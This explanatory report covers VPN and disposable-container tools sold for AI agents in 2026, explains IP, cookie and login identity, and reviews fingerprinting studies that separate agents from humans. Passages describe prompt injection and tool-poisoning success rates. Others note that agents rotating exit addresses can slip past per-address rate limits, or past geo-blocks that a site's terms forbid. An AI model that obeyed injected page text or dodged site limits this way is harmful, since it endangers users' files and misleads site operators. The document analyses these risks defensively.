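# Separate network identities for AI agents: masked IP addresses, disposable sessions and accountability

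## What an IP address, a session and a login reveal about an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out steps, such as opening web pages or filling in forms, toward a goal set by a person. An agent with a separate network identity has its own route onto the internet, so websites receive a different IP address from that of the person who gave it the task. In 2026 several sellers of virtual private networks (VPNs, services that relay a customer's traffic through their own servers) released tools for agents. TechRadar's *Privado VPN unveils an MCP server on Windows and macOS* lists ExpressVPN, Norton, Windscribe and PrivadoVPN among them. Norton's tool opens a new VPN connection for each request inside a temporary environment that it then deletes, according to TechRadar's *Norton VPN enters the AI agent space*.

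These tools involve three parties. The user is the person for whom the agent carries out a task. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys and controls the agent. For a personal assistant, the operator is usually also the user. The model provider is the company that hosts the language model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

A website can recognise a visitor by network address, by data the site has stored in the visitor's browser, or by a login. People call all three "identity", but a VPN changes only the address.

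### The path of one request

Suppose a user has a new prescription for lithium and asks an assistant on a laptop whether ibuprofen is safe to take with it. The assistant runs on the laptop, but its language model runs on the model provider's servers. Before contacting any medical website, the assistant therefore sends the provider the question and a credential, which can be a password, key or token that proves which account the request belongs to.

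*Security Risks of Agentic AI* (Zugec, 2025) explains that the model never communicates with outside websites directly. To open a web page, it returns a tool call, a short structured message that names a function and its inputs, and the software on the laptop runs that function. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) describes how agents that operate a browser repeat this in a loop. The agent sends the model the current state of the page, as a copy of the page's underlying structure, an annotated screenshot or both. The model returns tool calls, and the agent executes them in the browser and sends back the new state of the page.

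Many assistants send their tool calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released as open source in November 2024. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) calls it the standard method for connecting agents to outside tools and data. The MCP documentation describes three parts: a host, which is the application the user talks to; a client inside the host, which communicates with exactly one server; and the server, which offers a tool such as web search. The host keeps the full conversation and passes each server only the context it needs. In a sample call from the release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a program uses a tool named "search" to look up "otters". The call includes the program's name and version ("my-app", 1.0) but no information about the user.

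An MCP server can be a process on the user's machine or a remote service, and this affects which IP address a website receives. If a remote server fetches the page, the website gets that server's address. In the lithium example, the tool runs on the laptop, so the request has to go out through the user's home internet connection.

Every request on the internet carries an IP address, a number that other machines use to send the reply. The laptop's own address is valid only inside the home. The router replaces it with the public address that the internet service provider (ISP) has assigned to the household, and reverses the substitution when the reply arrives. All the devices in the home therefore share one public address, which belongs to a single subscriber account (Ford, Boucadair and colleagues, 2011, *Issues with IP Address Sharing*). The agent's request carries the same address as the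 user's own browsing and a flatmate's television.

The request then crosses the ISP's network. Most websites now use HTTPS, which encrypts the traffic between browser and site and hides from the ISP which page the agent opened, the login name and any messages. *Choosing the VPN That's Right for You*, a guide from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, lists the site's domain name, the time of the visit, and the sizes of the pages and files as still visible. The ISP can therefore record that somebody in the household contacted a hospital's website at 9.40 in the evening, but not that the page was about lithium. If a site covers only one illness, its domain name reveals the subject.

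The domain name is exposed because the browser's opening message to a site normally contains it unencrypted. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, specifies a way for the browser to encrypt this message and wrap it in an outer one with harmless contents. An observer on the route then learns which hosting company the browser has contacted, but not which of that company's sites. The standard dates from March 2026, according to the RFC Editor's notice *RFC 9849 on TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (2026). The protection is partial because the name can still leak through an unencrypted DNS query, the lookup that turns a domain name into an IP address, and a server address that hosts only one site identifies that site.

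The hospital's website receives the household's public IP address, from which it can estimate a rough location. Freedom of the Press Foundation adds that a site's owner can see which pages a visitor opened and for how long. The text of the page returns to the laptop, and the assistant sends it to the model provider because the model has to read it to answer. The provider then has the question, the relevant text and the answer, all under one account.

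### What a shared address identifies

A website cannot look up the household behind an IP address, but the ISP can, because it holds the subscriber's name and billing details. Even the ISP's records do not show which person or program in the home sent the request.

The address often covers far more than one home. IPv4, the older and still common format, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, and regional registries had handed out their free stock by the early 2010s. Many ISPs responded with carrier-grade address translation, a second substitution inside the ISP's network that puts many households behind one public address. Giotsas and Fayed, writing for the network company Cloudflare in *One IP address, many users*, report that a single IPv4 address may now stand for hundreds or even thousands of users. VPNs also put many users behind one address, but VPN customers have chosen to share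 it, while ISP customers usually don't know they are sharing.

Sites that treat an IP address as one person make mistakes. Giotsas and Fayed found that Cloudflare's customers limited traffic from carrier-shared addresses three times as often as traffic from other addresses, although the shared addresses had a lower average share of bot traffic (7% against 13.1%). They also trained a classifier to sort addresses into carrier-shared, VPN or proxy, and single-subscriber, and it was right 98% of the time on their test data. A website with such a tool has a good chance of recognizing a VPN address, even if it cannot identify who is using it.

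### What a VPN changes

When a VPN is on, software on the laptop encrypts outgoing traffic and sends it to a server that the VPN company runs. The server removes that layer of encryption and forwards the request from its own IP address, called the exit address. The website replies to that address, and the server passes the reply back to the laptop. Privacy Guides, a privacy advice site, notes that a VPN adds no encryption between its server and the website, so HTTPS is still necessary there.

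EFF warns that a VPN company can see the browsing data its customer has hidden from the ISP, and that most commercial VPNs take payment by credit card, which ties the traffic to a name. Some VPN companies promise to keep no logs, but EFF says the promise is no guarantee.

The table below shows the lithium request with and without a VPN, assuming that the site uses HTTPS without the encrypted opening message and that the VPN carries all of the laptop's traffic, including the call to the model provider.

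| Observer | Without a VPN | With a VPN |
|---|---|---|
| Local network (whoever runs or listens in on the Wi-Fi) | Domain names of the model provider and the hospital, times, amounts of data | An encrypted connection to a VPN server, its timing and volume |
| Internet provider | The same, plus the subscriber's name and billing details | The subscriber's details and an encrypted connection to a VPN server |
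| VPN company | Nothing | The home address, the customer's account and usually payment details, domain names, times, amounts of data |
| Website | The household's public address and rough location; pages opened; cookies; any login | The exit address and its location; pages opened, cookies and any login as before |
| Model provider | The account, the home address, the question, the page text that the assistant sends back | The exit address in place of the home address; everything else as before |

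The model provider's row changes least, even though the provider holds a lot of information. TechRadar's *Does a VPN protect your privacy when using ChatGPT or Claude?* makes the same point about ordinary chatbot use, that even the best VPN does not stop an AI company from reading and storing what a person types. For a medical question, that text is the most sensitive item in the exchange. If the VPN carries only the agent's visits to websites, and the assistant calls the model over the ordinary connection, the provider also receives the home IP address.

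### Agents on a laptop and agents in the cloud

All of this assumes that the agent runs on the user's own machine. Of the seven browsing agents that Wang and colleagues studied, five ran locally: OpenAI's Atlas browser, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, and the open-source programs Browser Use and Skyvern. The other two, ChatGPT Agent and Manus, ran on cloud machines that their providers control.

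A local agent's requests come from a home connection, and many such agents use an ordinary browser with a generic description of itself. Wang and colleagues conclude that a website cannot tell these agents from people by the address and that description alone. (Other traits of the browser and its behaviour can give an agent away.)

A cloud-hosted agent opens the page from the provider's network, so the hospital's website never receives the user's home IP address. When a ChatGPT user asks a question, OpenAI may visit a page under the name ChatGPT-User. Some providers deliberately make such traffic recognisable. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that the company signs the requests of one hosted browser so that sites can verify their origin. OpenAI also publishes the address ranges of several other products.

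Traffic from a cloud-hosted agent does not carry the user's address, so users of these agents had this kind of separation before VPN companies began to sell it. A VPN on the user's laptop adds little, because it changes the address that the model provider receives but not the one that the website receives. The drawback of cloud hosting is that the provider, which already has the user's question, also runs the browser that visits the sites.

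A provider's IP address gives a website limited information. OpenAI tells companies that its published ranges identify an OpenAI-operated network, "not a specific user or workspace", and that checking the address does not replace authentication. For ChatGPT apps, it advises using the address range to check which network the traffic came from, mutual TLS (in which both machines present certificates) to verify that the connecting software is ChatGPT, and OAuth 2.1 (a standard for granting access to an account) to establish who the user is.

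### Address, session and account

The IP address is the first of three layers of identity. It gives a site a rough location and the network operator's name, and the ISP's records link it to a subscription.

The second layer is the browser session. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website gives to a browser, which stores it and returns it with later requests to the same site. A session is the series of requests that the site links in this way. It lets the hospital's website know that the browser which read about lithium at 9.40 is the one that looked up kidney function at 9.45, even if the site has no idea whose browser it is. (MCP used to have sessions of its own, between client and server. The Model Context Protocol release of July 2026 retired them, and they had nothing to do with cookies or with a website's record of a visitor.)

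The third layer is the account, which a visitor logs into with a credential. A login connects the visit to any information the service has about the account holder, such as a name, an email address or a medical record. The login alone does not show whether the account holder or an agent used the credential.

Changing one layer leaves the other two unchanged. If the user turns on a VPN halfway through the visit, the site receives a new address, but the browser still sends the same cookie, so the site can continue the same session. If the agent instead starts a new browser in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs, the browser has none of the old cookies, but its requests still come from the home address. Even if the user takes both precautions, the hospital's patient portal can identify the patient by name once the agent logs in. Logging out doesn't change the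 address, and cookies can remain in the browser.

The account layer also exists in more than one place. The user has a subscription with the ISP and an account with the model provider. A remote MCP server may also require a credential, although Zugec notes that the protocol makes authentication there optional. Masking the address with a VPN leaves these accounts in place and adds one with the VPN company. If the user in the lithium example uses a VPN and does not log in at the hospital's site, the hospital has an exit address and a cookie, while the ISP, the VPN company and the model provider each hold an account that may identify the user by name.

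## How per-task VPN connections and disposable workspaces operate

The VPN in the lithium example relays everything the laptop sends, including the user's own browsing. Several tools that VPN companies released for agents in 2026 relay only the agent's requests. They open a per-task connection, a VPN tunnel that lasts for one prompt or task. Some also run the task in a disposable workspace, an isolated container that the tool deletes afterward along with its cookies, cache and session data.

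VPN for AI Agents, from the Romanian security company Bitdefender, does both. Bitdefender released it as a free public beta on 22 September 2026.

### Bitdefender's tool, step by step

The tool requires a Mac with an Apple processor and macOS 13 or later, according to TechRadar's *Bitdefender first to launch free 'temporary' VPN for AI Agents*. It works with Anthropic's Claude Desktop, OpenAI's Codex and the coding programs Cursor and OpenCode. Digital Trends notes that this selection leans towards developers, although Bitdefender pitches the tool at ordinary consumers. Stan (2026), in *Bitdefender built a VPN that hides your AI agent, not you*, reports that each application restarts once to load the new configuration. On the first run, the user also consents to telemetry, the automatic reporting of technical data to Bitdefender.

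Bitdefender built the tool as an MCP server. It stays dormant until the model calls it, as the model would call a search tool. For the lithium question, the steps would be these:

1. The user types the question, and the assistant sends it to the model provider over the laptop's ordinary connection.
2. The model returns a tool call that names Bitdefender's tool and a page on the hospital's website. The agent can also choose the country through which the request will go.
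3. The tool starts a new container and opens an encrypted tunnel to a Bitdefender server.
4. The server forwards the request to the hospital's website, which receives the exit address.
5. The page comes back through the tunnel, and the assistant sends its text to the model provider.
6. When the task ends, the tool closes the connection and deletes the container.

The rest of the laptop stays on its normal connection throughout, so the model provider still receives the home IP address.

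Bitdefender does not say in its announcement where the containers run, but they probably run on the user's Mac. According to TechRadar, the company recommends 16 GB of memory and about 10 GB of free disk space. The tool can use four exit locations at once, or eight on the recommended configuration. The Mac's memory would hardly matter if the containers ran on Bitdefender's servers. If they do run on the Mac, the HTTPS encryption also ends there, so Bitdefender's servers can learn which sites the agent visits but cannot read the pages.

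### One tunnel per prompt or per request

A single prompt can lead to dozens of requests. For the lithium question, an agent might open a search page, three pages on the hospital's site and a drug database. Bitdefender promises a container and a private connection for each prompt, and TechRadar describes one tunnel per prompt. But Stan, who goes through the company's list of claims, reports one container per prompt and a new tunnel for each request.

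The difference affects what the hospital can work out. With one tunnel per prompt, all three page visits arrive from the same exit address within a few minutes, and the site can group them. With a tunnel per request, the address may change from page to page. Stan lists this as one of Bitdefender's promises: a site that receives two requests has no way, at the network level, to tell that they came from the same prompt. (It may have other ways, such as cookies or the traits of the browser.)

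Some of the tool's features fit the per-request version better. An agent that compares a flight price in four countries during one prompt needs four routes, and Bitdefender advertises that its tool can do this kind of research in a single pass. Requests are also easier for an MCP server to work with than prompts, because the server can't automatically detect where one prompt ends and the next begins. Bitdefender does not explain how its tool groups the calls.

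The two accounts are compatible if each prompt gets one container and that container can open several tunnels. But in its announcement, Bitdefender commits only to a connection per prompt, so users have no firm promise that visits within one task will look unrelated.

### What the tool leaves uncovered

Bitdefender says that the tool protects the network connection and the IP address, and that prompts remain between the user and the AI provider. TechRadar adds that it does not protect the device's other apps or its browser. This limit makes the tool less useful on public Wi-Fi, one of its advertised uses. The operator of a café's network, for example, cannot see that the agent contacted a hospital, but can still see that the laptop is exchanging data with a model provider and which sites the user opens directly.

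The protection also depends on the agent sending its requests through Bitdefender's MCP tools, according to Digital Trends. If the application uses its own networking tools, the traffic may go out over the user's regular connection. A coding agent usually has several ways to reach the internet, such as a download command in the terminal or a web search built into the application. The model chooses among them, so the same question could go through the VPN one day and expose the user's home IP address the next. An ordinary VPN avoids this problem because it routes all of the machine's traffic.

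The tool also does not override a site's terms of service, its rate limits (caps on requests in a given time) or an existing ban on an address. Bitdefender advertises that agents can work past geo-blocks, which refuse visitors from certain countries. If a site's terms forbid such visits, a new exit address does not give the agent permission, and it may not get the agent past the block. In *Bitdefender Premium VPN Review 2026*, Gray (2026) tried the company's ordinary VPN with Netflix and found that the American, British and Canadian catalogues opened, while those for Japan, Mexico and Singapore stalled or did not load.

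That review covers Bitdefender's ordinary VPN, and it is unclear how much of it applies to the agent tool. Gray found no leaks of the home IP address or of DNS lookups in the ordinary VPN. TechRadar and Digital Trends report no such tests of the agent tool, so Bitdefender's own claims are still the only evidence that its main function works. Gray also had reservations about the company's privacy claims. Bitdefender says its VPN servers passed an independent audit in 2025, but it has neither named the auditor nor published the report. Its privacy policy lists another VPN company, IPVanish, as the processor of its VPN data, and gives no retention period for the IP addresses and device identifiers it collects to set up connections. Bitdefender did not say in its announcement of the agent tool whether the same servers, partner or audit apply to it.

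The tool appears not to have changed since its release. In September, FutureFive's *Bitdefender launches free VPN for AI agents in beta* (2026) reported that support for Windows and other systems would follow, but gave no date. On 2 October, FutureFive's *Bitdefender launches AI Guardian beta for Mac agents* (2026) listed the VPN among three products Bitdefender had introduced for agents that year, and mentioned no update to it.

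### Norton, Windscribe and ExpressVPN

VPN for Agents, from Norton's parent company Gen, is the closest product to Bitdefender's tool. Descriptions of its tunnels are equally imprecise. One TechRadar article describes a tunnel for each request, while another describes a separate connection for each agent and task. Himmat Bains, who leads the product, claims in Tom's Guide's *Norton VPN launches VPN for Agents* that it is the first in the industry to let agents work through several countries at the same time and the first that users don't have to install.

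The second claim suggests that Norton runs the containers on its own machines. If so, the website's encrypted connection ends on a Norton machine, and Norton could read the pages the agent opens as well as the names of the sites. For a medical question, that would be considerably less private than running the container on the user's laptop.

Windscribe supplies a VPN that the agent operates itself. Its guide, *Give Your OpenClaw Agent a VPN*, explains the setup for OpenClaw, a platform for assistants that browse, send emails and carry out tasks around the clock. The user installs Windscribe's command-line program on a Linux machine, logs in (a free account is enough) and adds a "skill", a package of instructions that teaches the agent to use the program. According to Tom's Guide's *Windscribe's new OpenClaw integration*, the agent can then connect, switch locations, check its remaining data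 allowance and disconnect without the user's involvement.

This opens one ordinary VPN connection for the machine. TechRadar describes the integration as mainly for agents that run on a dedicated machine, where all the traffic belongs to the agent. On a laptop that the user also works on, the user's browsing would normally go through the same tunnel. An agent that can disconnect the VPN can also expose the home IP address by mistake. Many VPN apps have a kill switch, which Gray describes as cutting the internet connection if the VPN drops. This guards against a failed tunnel, but it may not help if the agent disconnects deliberately and keeps browsing.

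In March, ExpressVPN (2026) released a beta MCP server that lets AI tools read the status and change the connection settings of the VPN app a user already has. Raath (2026), in *The AI era requires a new way to control your VPN*, stresses that this bridge between assistant and app is strictly local. That describes the link between the two programs, but an assistant with a hosted model still sends tool results, such as the app's report that it is connected through Spain, to the model provider. PrivadoVPN's server works the same way, and TechRadar gives its address as one that only programs on the same machine can reach.

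In ExpressVPN's design, the agent and the user share a VPN connection, so if the agent switches the app to Japan, the user's browser also connects through Japan. TechRadar calls the approach a workaround compared with Norton's, but it suits a developer who wants the assistant to switch the VPN's country while testing a website.

The table compares the four designs. The entries for Bitdefender and Norton are the companies' claims. The entries on shared tunnels follow from how an ordinary VPN app works.

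| Product | How the agent gets a tunnel | The user's own browsing | Disposable workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender VPN for AI Agents | The tool opens one when the agent calls it; up to four exit locations at once, or eight on the recommended hardware | Stays on the normal connection | Yes, one container per prompt |
| Norton VPN for Agents | The tool opens one per request or task, in several countries at once | Stays separate from the agent's traffic | Yes, deleted after the task |
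| Windscribe with OpenClaw | The agent connects and disconnects through a command-line program | Shares the tunnel, unless the agent has its own machine | Not part of the integration |
| ExpressVPN's MCP server | The agent changes the settings of the user's VPN app | Shares the tunnel | Not part of the server |

### What the disposable workspace is for

A disposable workspace has two purposes. VPN companies mostly advertise the first, which is to stop information from carrying over between tasks. Suppose an agent reads about lithium on a hospital's website on Monday, and the site stores a cookie in the workspace's browser. On Thursday, the user asks about kidney function and the agent returns to the same site. Deleting the workspace after Monday's task also deleted the cookie, so the site cannot use it to link the two visits.

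Bitdefender's claim that nothing carries over from one interaction to the next applies at most to the container. The assistant may still have Monday's conversation, the model provider may have stored it, and the hospital keeps its own record of both visits. If the assistant includes Monday's details in Thursday's search, it links the two tasks itself.

Deleting the container also complicates tasks that need an account. Bitdefender presents its tool as suitable for transactions, but a shop's login cookie is deleted with the container. The agent has to log in again for the next purchase, so it needs the user's credential each time.

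The second purpose is to contain damage. A web page can carry code that attacks the browser, and a downloaded file can carry malware. In an isolated container, the attack reaches the container's files and programs, which the tool soon deletes. The container also has none of the cookies from the user's everyday browser, so a malicious page cannot use the accounts the user is logged in to there.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a more thorough version for developers. Their agents work in sandboxes, isolated environments that companies such as Modal and Vercel can host, while Anthropic's service handles the model, tools and session state. According to Anthropic, Modal's sandboxes start in under a second and hundreds of thousands can run at once, so it is practical to give every task a new one. Vercel also keeps credentials out of the sandbox, and a firewall at its edge adds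 them to outgoing requests. Malicious code in the sandbox could still misuse that connection while the sandbox runs, but it could not copy a key and use it elsewhere later.

A container like Bitdefender's covers less because it holds only the web request, while the assistant runs outside it, often with access to the user's files. The assistant is therefore still exposed to prompt injection, an attack in which a web page contains text that the model wrongly treats as instructions. The container passes that text to the assistant as part of the page, as designed. If the model then follows the instructions and uses another tool to read private documents, this happens outside the container, and deleting the container does not undo the damage.

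Bitdefender has a separate product for this kind of risk, called AI Guardian. FutureFive describes it as a background service that checks each of an agent's actions against a policy on permitted tools, files and actions, then allows, flags or blocks it. The company cites research that tested 20 leading agents against more than 1,300 "tool-poisoning" attacks, which plant malicious instructions in the tools an agent uses. On average, 36.5% of the attacks succeeded, rising to 72.8% against the most vulnerable model. AI Guardian's first version supports Claude Code and OpenClaw, neither of which is among the four applications the VPN supports, so for now a user can't simply combine the two products in one assistant.

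Deletion can also destroy evidence of what went wrong, a drawback for anyone who later has to trace an agent's action.

### Separate from the user, or recognisable as an agent

The publicity for these products uses "identity" to mean two things. Bitdefender promises to protect the user's identity, meaning that websites do not receive the user's IP address. Other descriptions imply that the agent gains an identity of its own. FutureFive writes that Bitdefender chose to make the assistant appear online as a separate actor, and TechRadar compares each agent to an independent team member, whom colleagues can recognise when they meet again.

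The hospital's website could not tell that the same agent had visited on Monday and Thursday. The exit address may have changed between the visits, and even if it hadn't, other VPN customers could have used it in the meantime. Bitdefender's tool therefore provides separation without making the agent recognisable. It also leaves in place any login or key that the agent has borrowed from its user.

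Anchor, which sells browser infrastructure for businesses' agents, takes nearly the opposite approach. It says that its VPN provides dedicated addresses reserved for enterprises and is built into its system for agents' identities and credentials. A dedicated address can make an agent recognisable for as long as the agent keeps it. If a company runs fifty agents behind one address, a website can use the address to recognise the company but not to tell the agents apart.

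Whether a changing or a stable address is better depends on the task. Changing addresses suit an agent that researches an illness or compares prices across countries, because it doesn't need sites to recognize it between visits. Stan mentions a similar use from Bitdefender's list, stopping a site from tracing dozens of daily requests to one household. With a stable address, a site could combine the agent's visits into a single history. If the agent logged in under the user's name even once, the site could attach that name to the whole history.

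Changing addresses cause trouble for an agent that works in a company's accounts. Many services treat a login from Paris an hour after one from New York as a sign of a stolen password. Anchor complains that security systems block enterprise agents for this reason, and that authentication breaks. A stable address avoids this problem, and the service can add it to a list of permitted addresses, as sites can do with the ranges that OpenAI publishes for some of its products.

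### Keeping a home address off blocklists

Both approaches can protect the reputation of the user's home IP address. Websites and security companies keep records of addresses that have sent spam, attacks or too many requests, and they slow down or refuse further traffic from them. An agent that works around the clock can get its address blocklisted without any bad intent. Tom's Guide points out that if the agent uses the home connection, the home network suffers the consequences. The user and anyone sharing the connection, such as a flatmate, then lose access along with the agent.

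When the agent has a separate exit address, the block applies to that address instead. This benefit does not require a new tunnel for each task or a disposable workspace, since Windscribe's single connection on a dedicated machine also provides it.

With a shared exit address, however, an agent's behaviour affects the other customers who use it, and the agent inherits the reputation that earlier customers left behind. Anchor calls the shared addresses of older proxy networks "dirty" and sells dedicated ones as the remedy. A business with a dedicated address suffers only from its own agents' behaviour, but it bears the consequences alone. Stan reports that Bitdefender also promises a clean, non-residential exit address. An address pool that many agents use heavily may not stay clean for long, and a site that can recognise non-residential addresses may treat them with suspicion from the start.

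Bitdefender acknowledges that its tool does not override rate limits, but many sites count requests separately for each address. An agent whose requests come from several exit addresses can therefore exceed a site's limit without triggering it. If the site's operators notice, they can limit the VPN's whole range of addresses, which also slows down customers who stayed within the limit.

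## What websites can still link after the address is masked

When the agent in the lithium example uses Bitdefender's tool, the hospital's website receives a VPN server's address and no old cookies. It still receives information about how the agent's software opens the connection and how the agent moves around the page, along with whatever the agent types there. Some of this can help a site recognise a returning visitor, and some can directly identify the user.

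### Anonymity, pseudonymity and unlinkability

A person is anonymous to an observer that cannot distinguish them from the other members of a group, called the anonymity set. Anonymity depends on the observer, so the user can be one of thousands to the hospital and a named customer to the VPN company. It also comes in degrees, because a set of 2,000 people offers more protection than a set of two.

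A person is pseudonymous if they act under an identifier that does not reveal their real name to the people they deal with. The identifier can be a forum username or the number in a cookie. An observer can collect a record of everything done under the pseudonym and, if it ever connects the pseudonym to a name, attach the name to the whole record.

Two actions are unlinkable for an observer if it cannot tell, from the information it has, whether they come from the same agent or user. An observer can break unlinkability without proof if its guess is reliable enough to be useful. For example, a shop that is 90% sure two visits came from one customer can already adjust its prices.

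A site can use an ordinary cookie to link visits without knowing the visitor's name. Deleting the workspace mainly makes visits harder to link, while masking the address mainly helps with anonymity.

### Two requests from one prompt

Stan reports Bitdefender's claim that a site has no network-level way to link two requests from one prompt. The claim's accuracy depends on what "network-level" includes.

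If the claim covers only the IP address, it can hold when each request has its own tunnel, although two tunnels to the same country may end at the same server. But Bitdefender's announcement commits the company only to a private connection for each prompt, so requests from the same prompt may share an address. A shared address is a strong hint to the site that the requests are related, even if other customers use it too.

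"Network-level" could also include the way the software sets up its connection. A VPN server passes on the encrypted connection between browser and website without rewriting it, so changing the exit address doesn't change the browser's opening message. If Bitdefender builds all its containers from one template, which seems likely, two requests from one prompt will have matching opening messages. Requests from other customers' containers will match them too, so a match shows that the same kind of software sent both requests, but not that they came from the same prompt.

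The timing of requests is more useful for linking them on a quiet site than on a busy one. Suppose the hospital gets three visits an hour from this kind of software. If requests for the lithium page and the ibuprofen page arrive eight seconds apart, they almost certainly come from the same visitor. A large search engine might receive hundreds of similar requests in those eight seconds and learn very little from their timing. Bitdefender's claim is therefore reasonable for addresses but too strong for everything a site can observe.

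### Traits that survive a new address and an empty cookie jar

A fingerprint is a set of traits that lets a site recognise a kind of client without using cookies or an IP address. The site receives the first traits before it sends the page, when the browser sets up encryption by sending a message called the ClientHello. This message lists the encryption methods and protocol features the browser supports, and the list differs between programs.

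*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways of turning this message into a short code that a site can store and compare. JA3 computes the code from the protocol version, encryption methods, optional extensions and elliptic-curve settings. Chrome now shuffles the order of these extensions, which would change the code between connections, so the newer JA4 sorts them first. Encrypted Client Hello hides the message from observers along the route, but it doesn't prevent either method because the website's server still decrypts the message.

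The browser then sends HTTP headers, short lines that describe the browser, its preferred languages and the content it is requesting. Automated browsers sometimes send headers that contradict each other. In the recordings by Kang and colleagues, 93% of requests from AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, had one header that identified the browser as Edge and another that identified it as "headless" Chrome, which runs without a visible window. In 89% of its requests, Browser Use sent header combinations that no ordinary browser would produce.

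Once the page has loaded, a script on it can read further traits, such as the screen resolution, installed fonts, number of processor cores and time zone. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 cores and a single font, Calibri. A VPN does not change any of these values, and it can make the time zone stand out, for example if the exit address is in Tokyo and the browser reports Los Angeles time.

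The same script can record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse, and the server can record the intervals between requests. These patterns come from the agent's design, so they reappear in every new container.

Bitdefender does not say in its announcement whether its containers run a full browser. A simple download program would not run the page's script, so it would reveal no typing or mouse movement, but it could still be easy to recognise. Kang and colleagues also recorded three traditional web crawlers, programs that follow links and download pages automatically. None ran scripts, but a classifier identified all three perfectly from their connection setup alone.

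### How the two experiments worked

Wang and colleagues tested the seven browsing agents described earlier, including OpenAI's Atlas and the open-source Skyvern. They built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping for keyboards, and summarising a forum discussion in a reply. Each agent completed 1,000 trials, divided equally among the tasks. For comparison, 56 students did every task three times on their own computers.

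The researchers extracted 418 browser features and 50 features of the visitor's behaviour from each visit. They trained a classifier, FP-Agent, on 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest. It labelled each visit as one of the seven agents or as human.

Kang and colleagues built a similar system called MARK, which also uses the connection setup, the HTTP headers and the timing of requests. They tested AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern and agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each agent visited seven pages 30 times, and 30 people visited the same pages once.

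The pages presented five scenarios designed to reveal differences between agents. In one, a button appeared only when the mouse hovered over a panel. Another had quiz answers whose visible text did not match their labels in the page's code. The other three involved a submit button that might not work, a scrollable text with a button at the end, and a confirmation that appeared after 1.5 to 3 seconds.

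Both teams report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. A classifier scores high for an agent only if it finds most of that agent's visits and rarely mislabels other visits as that agent's.

### Connection and browser traits often overlap

Using browser features alone, FP-Agent reached an F1 score of 0.82 across the agents and humans. Most of its errors involved Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome, which had the same browser fingerprint on the Mac. The classifier labelled all of those visits as Atlas because Atlas produced that fingerprint most often in its training data.

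The overlap arose because these agents run in ordinary browsers on the user's computer, so the screen size they reported depended more on the computer than on the agent. It was 1440 by 900 pixels on the test Mac and 1536 by 864 on the Windows laptop.

Kang and colleagues ran into the same problem with connection traits. Their table of F1 scores for each kind of visitor shows how uneven the results were:

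| Visitor | Timing of requests | Connection setup | HTTP headers | Behaviour on the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Browser Use | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Claude | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Gemini | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Skyvern | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Human | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

A score of zero for Gemini means the classifier never correctly identified a Gemini visit from its connection setup or its headers. Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT were almost indistinguishable by either measure. The most useful connection trait was the order in which the browser lists its encryption methods. That order probably depends on whether the machine has hardware support for one of the methods, so it may separate two groups of machines more than two groups of agents.

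The high scores for humans also may not generalise. To protect participants' privacy, Kang and colleagues had them use a laptop belonging to the research team. A classifier could have scored well on "human" visits by learning to recognise that laptop's connections, without learning anything general about people.

### Typing, scrolling and mouse movement

Behaviour separated the agents much better. FP-Agent scored 0.999 with behavioural features alone and 1.000 with both sets combined. MARK also made no errors once it used behaviour. (Its 100% accuracy covers the six agents and the humans. Kang and colleagues left the crawlers out of that test because they produce no behavioural data.)

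The differences between how people and agents enter text are large enough to see without a classifier. Wang and colleagues measured an average gap of 120 milliseconds between students' keystrokes, compared with about 10 for Skyvern, 5 for Browser Use and 1.4 for Manus. Atlas, Comet and ChatGPT Agent pasted whole passages. ChatGPT Agent used the Windows paste shortcut even when its browser reported a Mac operating system. Claude for Chrome normally filled in a text field in one step. When prompted to type, it left gaps of about half a millisecond between keystrokes.

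All seven agents made the mouse pointer jump straight to each spot they clicked, whereas the students' pointers left curved trails. The agents also scrolled in jumps. Some went directly to the item they needed, probably because they had the page's code, while others moved down the page in stages.

A site needs some time to collect this evidence. FP-Agent's combined score levelled off after about a minute of activity, and its score on behaviour alone took about three minutes. MARK, which can also use the connection and the headers, exceeded an average F1 score of 0.6 after three requests. A browser often sends more than three requests to load a page because it fetches images and scripts separately. A site could therefore make a rough guess almost immediately, but with a score of 0.6 it would often be wrong.

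### From the laboratory to an ordinary website

The near-perfect scores would probably fall on a real website. Wang and colleagues tested this by training FP-Agent on two tasks and testing it on the third. With behaviour alone, the score dropped to 0.80 on the forum task, 0.74 on shopping and 0.63 on flight booking. Adding the browser features raised the scores to between 0.93 and 0.97. Those features don't depend on the task, but they might help less on the varied computers of real users, because in this test they came from the same few machines as the training data.

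MARK's test pages may have made the agents easier to tell apart. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the button that appeared on hovering. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the page with the delayed confirmation in all 30 runs, and MARK's features include which pages each visitor opened. A hospital's website has no such tests, and the agents that visit it have different prompts. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural accuracy may change with a site's design, and that new versions of the agents may make the classifier less accurate.

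The two studies suggest that a product's name is a poor guide to how it will behave, since the teams tested different tasks and probably different versions. Wang and colleagues recorded keystrokes from Skyvern for up to the last 20 characters of a text, while Kang and colleagues recorded none. ChatGPT Agent pasted its text in the first study, but OpenAI's agent typed each character in the second.

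Both classifiers also had to choose from a fixed list, so FP-Agent cannot recognise as a separate type any agent that was absent from its training data. Neither study included Bitdefender's tool, and it is unclear how fetching pages through a container changes an agent's fingerprint. The exit address itself should make little difference. When Kang and colleagues removed the features most likely to reveal where a visit came from, including the variety of source addresses, the combined score stayed at 1.000.

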